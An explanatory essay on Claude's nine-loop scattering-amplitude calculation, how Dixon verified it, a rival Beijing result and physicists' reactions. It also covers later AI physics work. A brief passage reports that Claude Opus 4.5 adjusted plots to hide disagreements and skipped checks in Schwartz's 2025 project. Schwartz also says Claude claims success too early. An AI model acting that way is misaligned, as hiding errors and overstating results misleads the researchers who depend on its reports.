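Woit concludes that Claude used known methods, and Dixon recognised them as ones that he and his collaborators had developed. Published calculations had already used the direct bootstrap, the route through the form factor, the arithmetic with primes and the translation by duality. Claude also delivered its answer in a format that Dixon's group had established, which Dixon guessed was a courtesy.

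The step most likely to be Claude's own is its use of the duality to shrink the form-factor calculation. Dixon and his colleagues could not have done this when they calculated the form factor through eight loops, because they discovered the duality only afterwards. Dixon and Liu then used it in the other direction, to get from the finished form factor to the amplitude. Claude apparently used it when it ran out of memory while calculating the form factor. A specialist who knew both papers might well have thought of this, and it is a practical improvement to a known method rather than a new principle. But the prompt did not suggest it, and without some such reduction the equations would not have fitted into memory.

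The published papers describe the steps of the method, but most of the work was in carrying them out. Claude had to write its own programs and keep its definitions consistent from one step to the next. The letters of the form factor and those of the amplitude look alike but mean different things, and translating between them involves square roots that become factors of one half. ITHome compares the calculation to a house of cards that one wrong sign or faulty line of code would bring down.

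## How the result was checked, and a second group's calculation

Dixon could check Claude's result without repeating the calculation. A bootstrap answer is the solution to a set of equations, and testing a solution takes far less work than finding one. For the $N = 76{,}000$ unknowns in Claude's calculation, ordinary elimination takes about $N^3/3$ multiplications, or $1.5\times10^{14}$. Substituting a solution back into the equations takes about $N^2$, or $6\times10^9$, roughly 25,000 times fewer.

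### Testing an answer without recalculating it

The one-loop form factor is small enough to test by hand. Its integrability equation adds three of the six coefficients, subtracts the other three and requires the total to be zero. All six are $-1$, so the total is zero. If one of the added coefficients were $+1$ by mistake, the total would be 2. Similar equations apply to neighbouring letters anywhere in a longer word, so a program can look up a few coefficients of the nine-loop symbol and test them without solving any equations.

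But doubling all six coefficients also gives zero. Equations like this one show that the answer is a possible function, not that it is the right one. To confirm that it is right, physicists need a second calculation or some independent knowledge of the amplitude.

Claude repeated the calculation with several primes, but this tests only the arithmetic, so the agreement between the direct route and the form-factor route is better evidence. 张 (2026) reports in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, an article for China's Science and Technology Daily, that more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients matched. The symbol on the surface $\Delta=0$ has 30 billion terms, so the matching coefficients must be either a sample or the coefficients of some shorter form of the answer. If they were a random sample and the two answers differed in one coefficient out of every 10,000, the chance of missing the difference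 would be $0.9999^{100{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000.

That comparison may still have been unable to detect one kind of error, because functions like the $Z$ of the six-loop calculation are zero everywhere on the surface. If Claude compared the two routes there, they would have agreed even if the direct route contained the wrong amount of such a function. Catching that mistake requires testing the amplitude away from the surface.

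Physicists can check a calculated amplitude in limits where they know it by other means, provided that the calculation did not use the same information as input. From six loops on, Caron-Huot and colleagues had to use some of the detailed predictions near the parallel limit as input, which left fewer for testing. At eight loops, Dixon and Liu's tests included a factorization limit and the self-crossing limit.

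The self-crossing limit is especially convenient for checking a nine-loop result. In this limit, the hexagon formed by the momenta crosses itself, and for some arrangements of incoming and outgoing particles the amplitude grows as powers of the logarithm of a small quantity $\delta$. Physicists can predict these growing terms without knowing the rest of the amplitude. SLAC's web page for data from the six-, seven- and eight-loop calculations, *Cosmically Normalized Six-Point Amplitudes*, lists them to 20 loops. The page's files for the multi-Regge limit and for the region near the parallel limit stop at eight loops, but the formulas behind them work at every order, so someone with the right programs can extend them.

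The limits also test different parts of the answer. On the self-crossing line, $\hat u=1$ and $\hat v=\hat w$, which gives

$$\Delta=(2\hat v)^2-4\hat v^2=0$$

The line therefore lies on the surface where the duality applies. A test on the line can catch mistakes in the 30 billion terms, but it cannot detect functions like $Z$. At the origin, where all three cross ratios are zero, $\Delta=1$. A test at the origin needs the amplitude for general momenta and can detect some of the functions that the duality misses.

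### Dixon's two weeks

Dixon received the result on 1 September. ITHome, which quotes from his blog post about it, reports that he spent two weeks checking the answer before confirming that it was correct. Woit writes in *Some HEP-TH News* that Dixon had techniques for validating such a result. Neither account lists the tests he ran or their outcomes.

Dixon most likely used the tests from 2023. His group already had tools for checking the output of its own transformers, and Claude's answer came in the group's format, so he could presumably run it through existing programs. A computer can do these checks quickly, so he may have spent some of the two weeks extending the predictions from eight loops to nine.

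Dixon wrote that while he was checking Claude's result, Claude was also checking all of his group's earlier work. The bootstrap rests on several educated guesses, such as the nine-letter alphabet, and until September nobody had tested them beyond eight loops.

Few people were better placed than Dixon to find a mistake, and a physicist whose record has just been broken has no obvious reason to overlook one. But Dixon also had a stake in the methods, since Claude's success reflects well on them. Dixon and colleagues cite the nine-loop result in a 2026 paper. Its acknowledgements list support from the US Department of Energy, partly through an award for AI in high-energy physics, and don't mention any AI company. But they cover only the research in that paper, so they would not include any fee for checking Claude's answer.

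### The calculation in Beijing

A few days after Anthropic's staff told von Hippel that they had met his challenge, he heard from a second group that had reached nine loops. Its leader, Song He of the Institute of Theoretical Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, is one of the three physicists behind the Cachazo–He–Yuan formula, a widely used way of writing scattering amplitudes. On 17 September, Song He, Jirong Jing and Xiang Li posted "The symbols of six-gluon MHV amplitudes through nine loops" on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. The files cover every order from two loops to nine.

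As 新智元 points out, this was eight days before Anthropic announced its result. It was also 16 days after Dixon received Claude's answer, so which group came first depends on whether one counts publication or completion. Neither group had a published nine-loop answer to copy when it did its work, which is why the order matters for the checking. Dixon's two weeks were also roughly over when the Beijing files became public.

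He's group also used AI, but in a smaller role. ITHome reports Dixon as saying that OpenAI's GPT-6 calculated some of the constraints, while the physicists built the overall framework themselves. Von Hippel likewise writes on 4gravitons that the AI assistance was much smaller than in Anthropic's case. Neither says which constraints GPT-6 calculated or how long the physicists would have needed without it.

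The Beijing group published only symbols, which leave out some constants. Restoring those constants is a substantial further step, which is probably why von Hippel credits the group with most, but not all, of the result. However, the Beijing files may cover more than Claude's answer does. The 30 billion terms reported for that answer cover only the surface $\Delta=0$, whereas a symbol of the amplitude would normally cover all momenta.

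Comparing the two results takes some care, because correct answers can look different word by word. The Beijing files start at two loops, which suggests that they contain the remainder function $R_6$, since this is zero at one loop. Claude followed the conventions of Dixon's group, which separates the amplitude into factors differently. Converting from one form to the other mixes loop orders. For example, the four-loop term of $\exp(R_6)$ is

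$$R_6^{(4)}+\tfrac12\left(R_6^{(2)}\right)^2$$

At nine loops, the conversion needs the results from all the lower orders, which the Beijing files include.

ITHome does not mention a direct comparison of the two results. Dixon and colleagues cite both for the statement that antipodal duality holds at nine loops. This is indirect evidence that the results agree, since citing both would make little sense if they were known to conflict.

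If they agree, the match is stronger evidence than the agreement between Claude's two routes, because human physicists designed the Beijing calculation and a different company's model helped with it. Both groups relied on the same literature and probably on many of the same assumptions, so the independent limits are still needed.

### What outsiders can confirm

Anyone with the necessary expertise can download the Beijing files and test them against the limits. It is less clear whether Claude's own files can be downloaded. 张 writes that the calculation files are on Zenodo, but Dixon and colleagues cite a Zenodo record only for He's group, and they cite Claude's write-up from a web page outside Anthropic's site. Either Anthropic also put files on Zenodo, or the newspaper confused the two groups. The newspaper adds that physicists have yet to examine and absorb the details of the method.

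It is easier to establish that the amplitude is correct than that Claude had little help. Dixon's check shows that the answer is right, and since no earlier answer had been published, Claude did not simply look it up. But the check would be just as convincing if a team of physicists had guided Claude at every step. The evidence that Claude had little help comes largely from what Anthropic's staff told von Hippel.

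Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that he had asked Anthropic to pay him because he is a freelance writer with no salary and would otherwise have used his holiday time to work on the post. He told the company at the outset that he would give his own opinion and not write an advertisement. Anthropic asked him to clarify a few points and add more detail on the science, but he did not change his message. He had signed nothing, so that he would be free to say so if the company pushed him too far. He does not expect further work from Anthropic and concludes that he has no incentive to lie for it.

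His openness makes it unlikely that he knowingly misled anyone. The greater risk is that the staff left something out and he couldn't have noticed. He admits that he did not start out sceptical, and says he would ask for the model's logs only if he had reason to be suspicious. Von Hippel also writes in the guest post that he is definitely not an AI expert. He knows the physics very well, so he could judge whether the staff's description of the method made sense. But judging how much steering a model needed is a different skill, and the logs would help with that more than a conversation would.

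The logs would show every message the staff sent, including any that contained physics. They would also show any runs the staff abandoned and what Claude downloaded. SLAC's page has the complete list of functions up to weight 11, the building blocks for predictions near the parallel limit, and much of the eight-loop answer. According to ITHome, Claude wrote all its code from scratch, but it could still have started from these files. That would be legitimate, since any physicist would do the same, but Claude would have had to construct much less for itself than the one-sentence prompt suggests.

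The prompt also leaves out whatever instructions Claude Science gives the model. ITHome describes the product as a system that makes Claude follow rigorous rules. People at Anthropic wrote those rules, and some of the rules may have helped Claude keep going for days or check its work. This makes the result weaker evidence of what the language model could do without that system, but it doesn't weaken the claim about what a physicist can now buy, since customers get the same product.

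Von Hippel's best reason for trusting the staff is still that other scientists can try similar problems with the same model. At one to two thousand dollars for a route, many research groups could afford an attempt. But repeating the nine-loop calculation would no longer be a clean test, because a model with web access can now find the Beijing files and Claude's write-up. An outsider would have to switch off web access, which would also cut off papers and data the model may have relied on, or choose a related problem with no published answer. The next-to-MHV amplitude is one candidate, since Caron-Huot and colleagues took it only to six loops.

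A single failure on such a problem would not prove that the staff exaggerated, because a model can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Woit's term "one-shot" describes how the successful run began. To estimate how often Claude would complete the calculation, outsiders would need to know how many runs Anthropic started, or pay for several of their own.

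## What von Hippel and other physicists concluded

In September 2026, shortly before von Hippel described the nine-loop calculation, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Von Hippel wrote on 4gravitons that Anthropic's result was "a lot easier than a Millennium problem" but also a lot cheaper. By his figures, OpenAI spent $15 million on Navier–Stokes and Anthropic about $1,000 on the amplitude. The $15 million is still 3,750 times as much as $4,000, the top of the reported range for the combined cost of Claude's two routes.

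Von Hippel called the nine-loop amplitude a significant next step in an ongoing research programme. He thinks it is weak evidence about whether AI can make breakthroughs that define a field, but good evidence about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can do now. He had been following what scientists do with these tools, so he was not surprised that Claude could carry out a clear recipe. His mistake was to overestimate how much computing power the recipe needed. He writes that he did not learn much about the larger risks of AI.

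Von Hippel was more confident that the models are improving, and doubts that Anthropic could have done this six months earlier, around March. The closest comparison is the December 2025 project in Schwartz's *Vibe physics*, where Claude Opus 4.5 adjusted plots to hide disagreements and skipped standard checks until Schwartz named them. A model with those habits would probably have ruined a nine-loop calculation. But a bootstrap exposes many mistakes by itself, because wrong equations usually have no solution, and Schwartz's problem had no such safeguard. Someone could test von Hippel's guess by giving the nine-loop problem to a model from early 2026, which cannot have seen the answer in training.

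Von Hippel also warns against assuming that AI will never be more powerful or cheaper than it is now: "If you think there's a limit, you need to argue for it." In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*.

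One can argue for a limit, at least for high-loop amplitudes. Cai and colleagues estimated that the computation in an ordinary bootstrap grows at least sixteenfold with each loop. Running the code for Claude's direct route reportedly cost about $100. At that rate of growth, ten loops would cost $1,600, twelve about $400,000 and thirteen more than $6 million, however cheap the language model became. A more capable model would face the same growth if it followed the same method, though a better method might avoid it.

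### Whether Anthropic met the challenge

Anthropic met the challenge in that Claude calculated a quantity von Hippel had named, at a price an academic could pay. The MHV result is a fair answer because the August post did not specify a helicity arrangement and the eight-loop record was also for the MHV amplitude.

But von Hippel had also asked AI companies to show that an expected computational limit does not matter, and his argument about nanobots depended on this part of the challenge. It is doubtful whether Claude showed this, because computing power may not have been what stopped physicists at eight loops.

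Claude's direct route used a published method, free software and the equivalent of 96 processors for a week. Many universities could have supplied that much computing power. Song He's group in Beijing also got most of the result, with much less help from AI. Von Hippel concludes that the problem did not require a new technique, though both groups would have needed one if nine loops had required far more computing power than academics have.

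Physicists probably lacked the time to do the calculation. According to ITHome, Dixon's team had struggled with nine loops for about two years after finishing eight. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist who worked with Dixon on training transformers, wrote on X that he wished the group had had the time and resources to put into it. The work required writing long programs, keeping the conventions consistent and finding every wrong sign, and Claude did it for less than a researcher earns in a month.

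The best evidence for a real bypass is the route through the form factor, where Claude used antipodal duality to fit the equations into memory. But the direct route reached the same amplitude, apparently without this trick, so the memory problem blocked only one of the two routes. The direct route could also contain a bypass, since the published version had stopped at seven loops and Claude may have found efficiencies on the way to nine. Specialists would have to study Claude's programs to find out.

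The Beijing calculation is also an imperfect comparison, because the physicists might not have been able to finish it without GPT-6. Still, they built the framework themselves, which makes it hard to argue that only an AI could have found a way past the limit. Most likely, Claude reliably carried out a long, known procedure, and people had overestimated the computing power it needed. In that case the result does not support von Hippel's argument about nanobots, which needed an example of AI overcoming a real computational barrier.

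### Problems that someone else could solve

On 4gravitons, von Hippel offers scientists a rule: if you cannot solve a problem, but think someone with better programming skills or expertise in another field could, AI can probably solve it.

The nine-loop amplitude fits the part about programming. OpenAI's gluon proof fits the part about other fields, since it began with an old-fashioned technique that none of the human authors was known for using. Woit describes a later example in *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026). Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist on a one-year visit to OpenAI, used the company's model GPT-6 Astra to extend a 1998 result in lattice gauge theory, which replaces continuous spacetime with a grid of points. Woit knew of nothing Craig had previously written on this subject, and was interested to see him use AI as a replacement for expertise. AI replaced it only in part, because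 Craig also refined the strategy over several rounds with outside experts.

The rule depends on a guess by someone who cannot solve the problem, and even people who know the subject well can disagree. Von Hippel thinks known methods and enough computing power would solve seven-loop supergravity, which would make it a good candidate for AI. Edison thinks it needs new insights from physics, in which case the rule does not apply.

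A scientist who lacks the expertise to solve a problem may also be unable to check the answer. Schwartz deliberately chose a calculation he could have done himself, and he still needed hours to find its most serious mistake. Dixon could check the nine-loop result because he already had independent predictions in several limits. Craig and his colleagues proposed tests of their method, including computer verification of the proofs. The rule is safest where checks like these exist, and it may mislead people most when they work in unfamiliar fields.

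Von Hippel excludes quantum gravity, the search for a theory that combines gravity with quantum physics, though he had seen people online discuss AI solving it. He thinks that "solving quantum gravity is a question of which bullets you're willing to bite". Every approach requires physicists to accept something they may dislike. String theory, for example, needs extra dimensions that no experiment has detected. No one can use technical skill to decide which of these drawbacks to accept, so von Hippel thinks that if an AI ever settled the question, it would do so as a "superpersuader".

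This is convincing as long as several consistent theories agree with every experiment physicists can do. But calculations can change what physicists must accept to keep a theory. For example, the five-loop result made the finite N=8 supergravity that von Hippel hoped for in 2017 look less likely. Another calculation might show that some approach contradicts itself, and physicists would then have to drop it whatever their tastes. So even an AI that isn't persuasive could shorten the list of options, though perhaps not to one.

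Woit's jokes on the subject suggest that the last step would be hard because each side can use the same model without changing its opinions. He imagines asking a superintelligent Claude whether the popular idea that spacetime comes from quantum information is nonsense, and bets that he already knows the answer. In *First Concrete Evidence for String Theory* (2026), he mocks string theorists for using Claude to argue that they have finally found evidence for their theory.

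### Scooped twice

In his blog post, as ITHome reports it, Dixon joked that people seemed to enjoy telling him they had finished nine loops. A machine had scooped him first, and then a team of humans working with a machine had done it again. He gave two reasons for not being heartbroken. First, his own group was already training transformers to predict higher loops, because it could verify any candidate answer a machine produced. Claude is also a transformer, though he guessed it was about a million times larger than theirs. Second, Claude had used methods he and his collaborators had developed. He wrote that Claude might understand his 2019 and 2023 papers better than anyone except him and his co-authors.

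He considers it a great success that a language model can organise such a calculation and follow physicists' complicated recipes. He expects a deeper shock if models start to propose new physical principles before people do. Von Hippel draws a similar distinction between a recipe and a breakthrough.

Cranmer was less cheerful. He wrote that he had just learned Anthropic had scooped his group and was still digesting the news, though it was not a complete surprise. The group had spent years trying to make small, specialised networks useful for this problem. A general model succeeded with a different method, writing ordinary programs instead of predicting the coefficients.

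Some of the press coverage claimed more than the physicists did. Sabah's *Yapay zeka teorik fizikte ilk anlamlı başarısına imza attı* (2026), a Turkish report based on an article by the science writer Ethan Siegel, calls the calculation AI's first meaningful success in theoretical physics. It also says physicists will now get more precise predictions to compare with experiments, but this amplitude cannot provide them because planar N=4 super Yang-Mills theory does not describe nature. The report mentions a hope that AI will next calculate loops in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, where an extra loop could matter to experimenters.

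In a comment below 张's article, editors at China's Science and Technology Daily were more careful. They write that AI found no new physics and worked within a framework people had already proposed. They call it a strong partner that does not yet pose new problems or create new models. They also credit Claude with breaking a 12-year-old record, but the eight-loop record was three years old. Dixon's team took 12 years to get from three loops to eight.

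### Insight or replacement

Woit had already noticed that physicists were posting many more high-energy theory preprints each month. He attributed the increase to language models and had not heard of many significant results among the preprints. The nine-loop amplitude was clearly harder, but Claude seemed to have used known methods. Woit asked whether such tools would help theorists find new methods and understand amplitudes better, or would let anyone with a couple of thousand dollars and no expertise replace them.

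Such a person could have typed the prompt for the nine-loop calculation, but would have had trouble checking the answer. Specialists also chose the problem, which Volovich proposed and von Hippel took up. Choosing the problem and checking the answer are real contributions, but they take much less time than the calculation did, and a field may need fewer people to make them.

There is already a small example of theorists using the result in a search for understanding. In October, Dixon and colleagues cited it as support for antipodal duality in a paper about a related puzzle, quantities that turn into themselves when one reverses the words of their symbols and changes the momenta in a suitable way. They studied a relative of planar N=4 super Yang-Mills theory in which the answers consist of ladder integrals. The integral $f_p$ comes from a ladder-shaped diagram with $p$ loops, and the transformation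 changes the first three as follows:

$$f_1\to f_1,\qquad f_2\to f_2+Lf_1,\qquad f_3\to f_3+2Lf_2+L^2f_1$$

Here $L$ is a product of two logarithms. Two of the three integrals change, but the combination $f_1f_3-f_2^2$ does not, because the extra terms cancel:

$$f_1\left(f_3+2Lf_2+L^2f_1\right)-\left(f_2+Lf_1\right)^2=f_1f_3-f_2^2$$

The paper gives a general formula for many such combinations and explains why they work. The nine-loop symbol, which has 30 billion terms, confirms that the original duality holds at one more order, but the calculation does not explain why. If theorists mainly want explanations, they still have much to do after Claude's work.

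Several readers of Woit's blog were not very surprised. One wrote that machines have long been replacing human calculators, and that physicists should welcome a tool that relieves them of such enormous tasks. Another thought the challenge resembled work that AI already does well, such as programming and formal proof, and wondered how it would handle work that requires physical intuition and taste. An astrophysicist thought that AI could probably already turn an existing dataset into a publishable paper, but expected this to produce many more uninteresting papers.

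The comparison with human calculators leaves out how physicists learn. In an earlier post on 4gravitons, von Hippel argues that the main purpose of a student's project is to train the student rather than to produce a paper. He acknowledges that students turn out well without calculating long strings of digits by hand as Leonhard Euler did, but says that programming a numerical calculation still teaches them to be exact about what they mean. Someone who prompts an AI needs the same skill to check its output, but has less chance to learn it.

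Opinions about AI's role in science also depend on what people think of scientists. Von Hippel describes two groups who agree that AI can do routine work and not much else. Those who think academia is mostly fine expect AI to free scientists for creative work, while those with a low opinion of academia think many scientists were never creative and are happy to see AI replace them. He adds that companies currently get good publicity from building AI physicists but will not always do so, which is a risk for theorists who plan their careers around cheap access to such models.

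### Whether a lab should ask first

Dixon heard from Anthropic only when it had an answer. Von Hippel had expected the company to talk to an academic before it started, and was "more than a little blindsided" when it did not. He felt lucky that Dixon did not seem angry with him, though he thought anger would have been understandable.

His expectation came from cases like OpenAI's gluon paper. According to the Harvard Gazette, OpenAI invited Andrew Strominger to bring a problem of his own. He chose one his team had failed to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. Alex Lupsasca of OpenAI thought the model would probably fail and that the physicists' feedback would help improve it. When the model succeeded, the physicists checked the proof and published it as co-authors.

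Von Hippel has since told Anthropic to contact one of the scientists involved before it tries anything else on his list. He thinks this is polite, and also useful, because the scientists can check that the company understands the problem and has a plan for verifying the result. The nine-loop amplitude happened to be easy to verify. If another problem were harder to verify, a company might announce a wrong answer or leave specialists to spend months checking the answer.

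Anthropic has a reasonable defence. Nobody owns a problem in physics, and von Hippel had publicly asked AI companies to solve this one. Dixon had shown his own challenge to AI researchers in April. Advice from Dixon could also have spoiled the test, because nobody would have known how much of the success was his. This is a good reason not to take advice, but Anthropic could have told Dixon that it was starting and asked him for nothing.

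Such a notice would help students and postdocs most, since they have the least time to recover from a lost project. But a lab that can attempt a problem for a few thousand dollars may attempt dozens, and announcing every attempt could scare researchers away from problems that its model then fails to solve. A lab could reduce this harm by also reporting its failures.

Staying silent after a success is harder to defend. Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) discusses OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists in a precise mathematical sense. OpenAI's models produced the proof on 9 September, but the company waited for a computer-checked version before announcing it in October. It then gave the details only to a small group led by the physicist David Gross. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing its results called for immediate publication. Other people were working on the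 same problem and posting their progress publicly. By contrast, Anthropic sent its result to Dixon less than four weeks after von Hippel set the challenge.

### A private apocalypse

Von Hippel returned to the people who lose such races in "An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You", his Halloween post on 4gravitons. He finds it oddly comforting that most frightening stories about AI end in a catastrophe everyone shares. He writes instead about a loss that each person would face alone.

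Von Hippel had been reading quotations from a collection of mathematicians' reactions after OpenAI solved hundreds of difficult open problems. Most of them were wondering how they would cope with what AI can already do in mathematics, rather than worrying about the end of civilisation. He describes two kinds of people who might struggle. Some are competitive and want to be the best in the world at something, and would have to accept that they never will be again. Others want accomplishments of their own, and would know that a stranger could hear about their problem, try it on a whim, and get so far ahead that they could never catch up.

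He thinks most of these mathematicians would keep their jobs, because universities will still need people to teach. But they would have to care more about whatever AI cannot do and less about the work that had defined them. Their friends in other fields would not quite understand the change, and friends outside academia would understand it even less.

Von Hippel's scenario of a stranger with a whim is close to what had happened to Dixon's group two months earlier, though he does not mention it in the post. Dixon could take comfort that Claude depended on his methods, but a younger researcher who had hoped to make a name with the nine-loop calculation would not have had that consolation.

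Even a mathematician who solves a problem first can feel a loss. Alpöge had regarded the Riemann hypothesis as sacred since childhood. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* reports that when he announced the proof, he wrote that it was natural to feel "a loss of a principal guiding light". He also believed that he was seeing the beginning of something far greater across science. But Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with Claude, whereas the mathematicians in von Hippel's post were reading about other people's solutions.

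## Other physics problems given to AI, October to December 2026

The nine-loop amplitude suited Claude unusually well because physicists had published the method and could easily check the answer. In the following weeks, physicists and AI companies published results on several other questions in theoretical physics. The model again followed a known method for some of these, but others required it to supply more of the argument itself and had answers that were harder to check.

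### Integrals that suit a language model

Matthew Schwartz spent two weeks in December 2025 correcting Claude's work on a collider calculation. In the summer of 2026 he changed his approach and let the model look for "Claude-shaped" problems, the kind that current language models do best, as he recounts in *Claude-shaped science* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, these problems draw on Claude's broad knowledge, its programming and mathematics, and its speed at reading papers and data.

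This work led to BootLoops, an open-source collection of programs that a language model can run and extend. Schwartz (2026) writes in *BootLoops* that he set the targets and standards, while Claude planned each calculation, ran the programs and wrote new ones as needed, including about a hundred for Feynman integrals. The programs, rather than Claude, computed every number in the results.

The main physics target was single Feynman integrals, the building blocks of amplitudes. Claude bootstrapped most of them, working out the alphabet from the places where each integral can become singular. The known conditions left 100 to 1,000 coefficients unknown. To find them, the programs evaluated the integral numerically to very high precision and looked for exact formulas that fit the numbers.

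One of the thirty integrals, the three-loop "banana", has two points joined by four lines of equal mass. Its solution contains a constant whose decimal expansion begins 8.414398322117159. A program searches for whole numbers that combine such a value with known constants to give zero. Here it would find

$$1\times 8.414398322117159\ldots \;-\; 7\,\zeta(3) = 0,\qquad \zeta(3)=1+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{27}+\dots$$

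There are only about 40,000 pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100, far too few for one to match sixteen digits by accident.

Each formula had to agree to at least thirty digits with a separate numerical evaluation, at momenta and masses that Claude had not used to find it. The formulas for all thirty integrals passed. Fifteen of the integrals were already in the literature, and Claude's formulas agreed with the published ones. Schwartz found no earlier calculation of the other fifteen. He points out that agreement to thirty digits is overwhelming numerical evidence but not a symbolic proof.

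This test rules out the kind of plot adjustment that occurred in his earlier project, because smoothing a curve cannot make it agree to thirty digits at points left out of the fit.

Schwartz says that no single ingredient of BootLoops' methods is new, so it resembles the nine-loop calculation in that respect. But some of its integrals are closer to experiment, including two-loop integrals for a quark and an antiquark turning into two W bosons, with the exact mass of the top quark. Many of the integrals also involve elliptic curves or the higher-dimensional shapes called Calabi–Yau manifolds, whereas the six-particle MHV amplitude needs only the nested integrals of the ordinary symbol. The thirty results show that Claude can use the bootstrap on more complicated functions, though only for one integral at a time.

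### Correct answers that nobody needed

The same programs also work outside physics. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. To compare a fair coin with one of unknown bias $x$, statisticians average the probability of that particular sequence over every possible bias:

$$I(8,2)=\int_0^1 x^8(1-x)^2\,dx$$

This is the same kind of object as a Feynman integral, with the numbers of heads and tails in place of the powers of the diagram's factors. Integration by parts relates neighbouring cases:

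$$I(k+1,m-1)=\frac{k+1}{m}\,I(k,m)$$

Starting from $I(0,10)=1/11$ and applying this eight times gives $1/495$. A fair coin gives the same sequence with probability $1/1024$, so the data favour a biased coin by a factor of about 2.1. Biologists use much larger integrals of this kind to compare possible family trees of species. They usually estimate these integrals by random sampling, but BootLoops can calculate many of them exactly.

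Claude found connections like this in many fields. NDTV Profit reports that Schwartz counted 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. The manuscripts included a model of how forest trees live and die, an analysis of 5.7 billion pairs of human mutations, and a database of word stress in 6,072 languages.

However, many of the connections were at first "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable", according to the summary of Schwartz's post. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz worked similarly with experts in other fields to steer the toolkit towards questions that matter in those fields. He admits that he can judge Claude's claims in his own subject but tends to agree with them elsewhere. He also says that Claude claims success too early, works through long calculations when it should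 build a faster tool, and can't be trusted to judge what is interesting.

Von Hippel's rule is that AI can probably solve a problem if someone with different expertise could. The rule applies only to problems whose answers a scientist already wants. Claude could search eighteen fields for integrals it knew how to do, but an ecologist had to point out that nobody had been waiting for one of the results. The nine-loop calculation didn't test whether AI can judge which results people want, because specialists had chosen the amplitude in advance.

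### A proof with a physicist's strategy

Nathaniel Craig's paper with GPT-6 Astra, *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, began with the decades-old question of how to define the weak force precisely on a grid of points, as lattice gauge theory does for the strong force. This is difficult because the weak force acts only on left-handed particles, those whose spin points against their motion when they travel near the speed of light.

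In Martin Lüscher's approach, the set of left-handed states on the grid depends on the force field. To add up the particles' contributions, a physicist has to choose a basis for those states, and a different choice multiplies the result by a phase, $e^{i\theta}$, where $\theta$ can depend on the field. The difficulty is making the phases fit together smoothly over all possible fields without breaking the symmetry on which the force is based. In 1998 Lüscher proved that this is possible for abelian forces, which resemble electromagnetism in that the order of two symmetry transformations does not matter. His proof does not cover the weak force, for which the order matters.

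Craig proposed and refined the strategy for extending Lüscher's proof. Astra then led the proof and carried out the tests, including checks in the proof language Lean. The 123-page manuscript combines sections Craig wrote with his extensive rewrites of Astra's argument. It covers some non-abelian cases, including the Standard Model's.

Astra's task therefore differed from Claude's nine-loop calculation. Astra had Lüscher's paper as a model but no tested recipe for the harder case, and it had to produce an argument rather than a very long list of coefficients. Craig also contributed more, choosing the problem, the approach and the tests.

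The approach grew out of work that started in the 1980s, and most researchers gave it up after the 1990s. Craig's paper cites nearly sixty other proposals for the same problem. The new result still does not define the theory as the grid spacing shrinks to zero, and it gives physicists no practical way to calculate with the weak force. Physicists can use Lean to check that a step in the proof is correct, but not to judge whether this was the right approach to revive.

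The proof behind OpenAI's result on the existence of Yang–Mills theory was longer, at 1,147 pages, and harder to check. OpenAI entrusted it to five physicists, who announced on 27 October that they would not publish it until they were sure it was right (Lausson, *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*, 2026). They released it on GitHub on 10 November with a part still missing (Lausson, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, 2026). That was two months after OpenAI's models had produced it, whereas Dixon needed only two weeks to check Claude's answer, because he could test it without following how Claude had reached it.

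### The sign of one coefficient

Anthropic announced two further results in November. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) describes both as connected with the search for a theory of quantum gravity. One concerns N=4 super Yang-Mills, the theory used in the nine-loop calculation, but at a finite temperature and on a small three-dimensional sphere.

Physicists believe that this theory is equivalent to a theory of gravity in a curved spacetime called anti-de Sitter space. When the gravitational system heats up, a gas of particles gives way to a black hole, a change called the Hawking–Page transition. In the equivalent theory without gravity, confined gluons become free. The transition is abrupt, like water boiling, when the coupling is strong, and physicists wanted to know whether it is still abrupt when the coupling is weak. EconoTimes' *Anthropic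 Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) traces the question to a 2003 study, which left open whether there is a single abrupt transition or two continuous ones.

The answer depends on a quantity $u$, the Polyakov loop, which is zero when the gluons are confined and non-zero when they are free. Near the transition, each value of $u$ has a cost

$$S = N_c^2\left(a|u|^2 + b|u|^4\right)$$

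and the system settles where the cost is lowest. The coefficient $a$ is positive at low temperature and falls through zero as the temperature rises. If $b$ is positive, the lowest point moves smoothly away from $u=0$ once $a$ turns negative. If $b$ is negative, a second low point already exists at large $u$ while $a$ is still positive, with a hump between the two at

$$|u|^2=\frac{a}{2|b|}$$

The system then jumps from one low point to the other, which makes the transition abrupt (physicists call it first-order).

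At the lowest order of approximation, $b$ is zero, so the theory sits exactly on the borderline. The first contribution to $b$ comes from three-loop diagrams. Claude calculated it as

$$b=-1.481\times10^{-3}\,\lambda^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the coupling. The number is tiny, but the factor $N_c^2$ in front grows without limit in the planar theory, so only the sign matters. Because $b$ is negative, the transition is abrupt. The two low points and the hump also correspond to the three gravitational solutions, which are the gas, a large stable black hole and a small unstable one. The calculation does not show that the transition stays abrupt at every coupling between weak and strong.

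*A first order deconfinement transition in large N Yang-Mills theory* (2005) was a close precedent. It calculated the corresponding three-loop terms for gluons alone and also found an abrupt transition. The N=4 theory adds gluinos and scalars, so there are more diagrams and more ways to make a mistake. This was again a long calculation with a known plan, and the obstacle was probably the labour.

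According to the Russian technology site iXBT, several copies of Claude worked independently on parts of the problem while another copy coordinated them. They compared the results with exact solutions and earlier calculations. A physicist checked several known cases, and a second Claude calculation by a different method gave the same answer. One group of coefficients came from a single method, but the preprint estimates that an error there could not change the sign of $b$.

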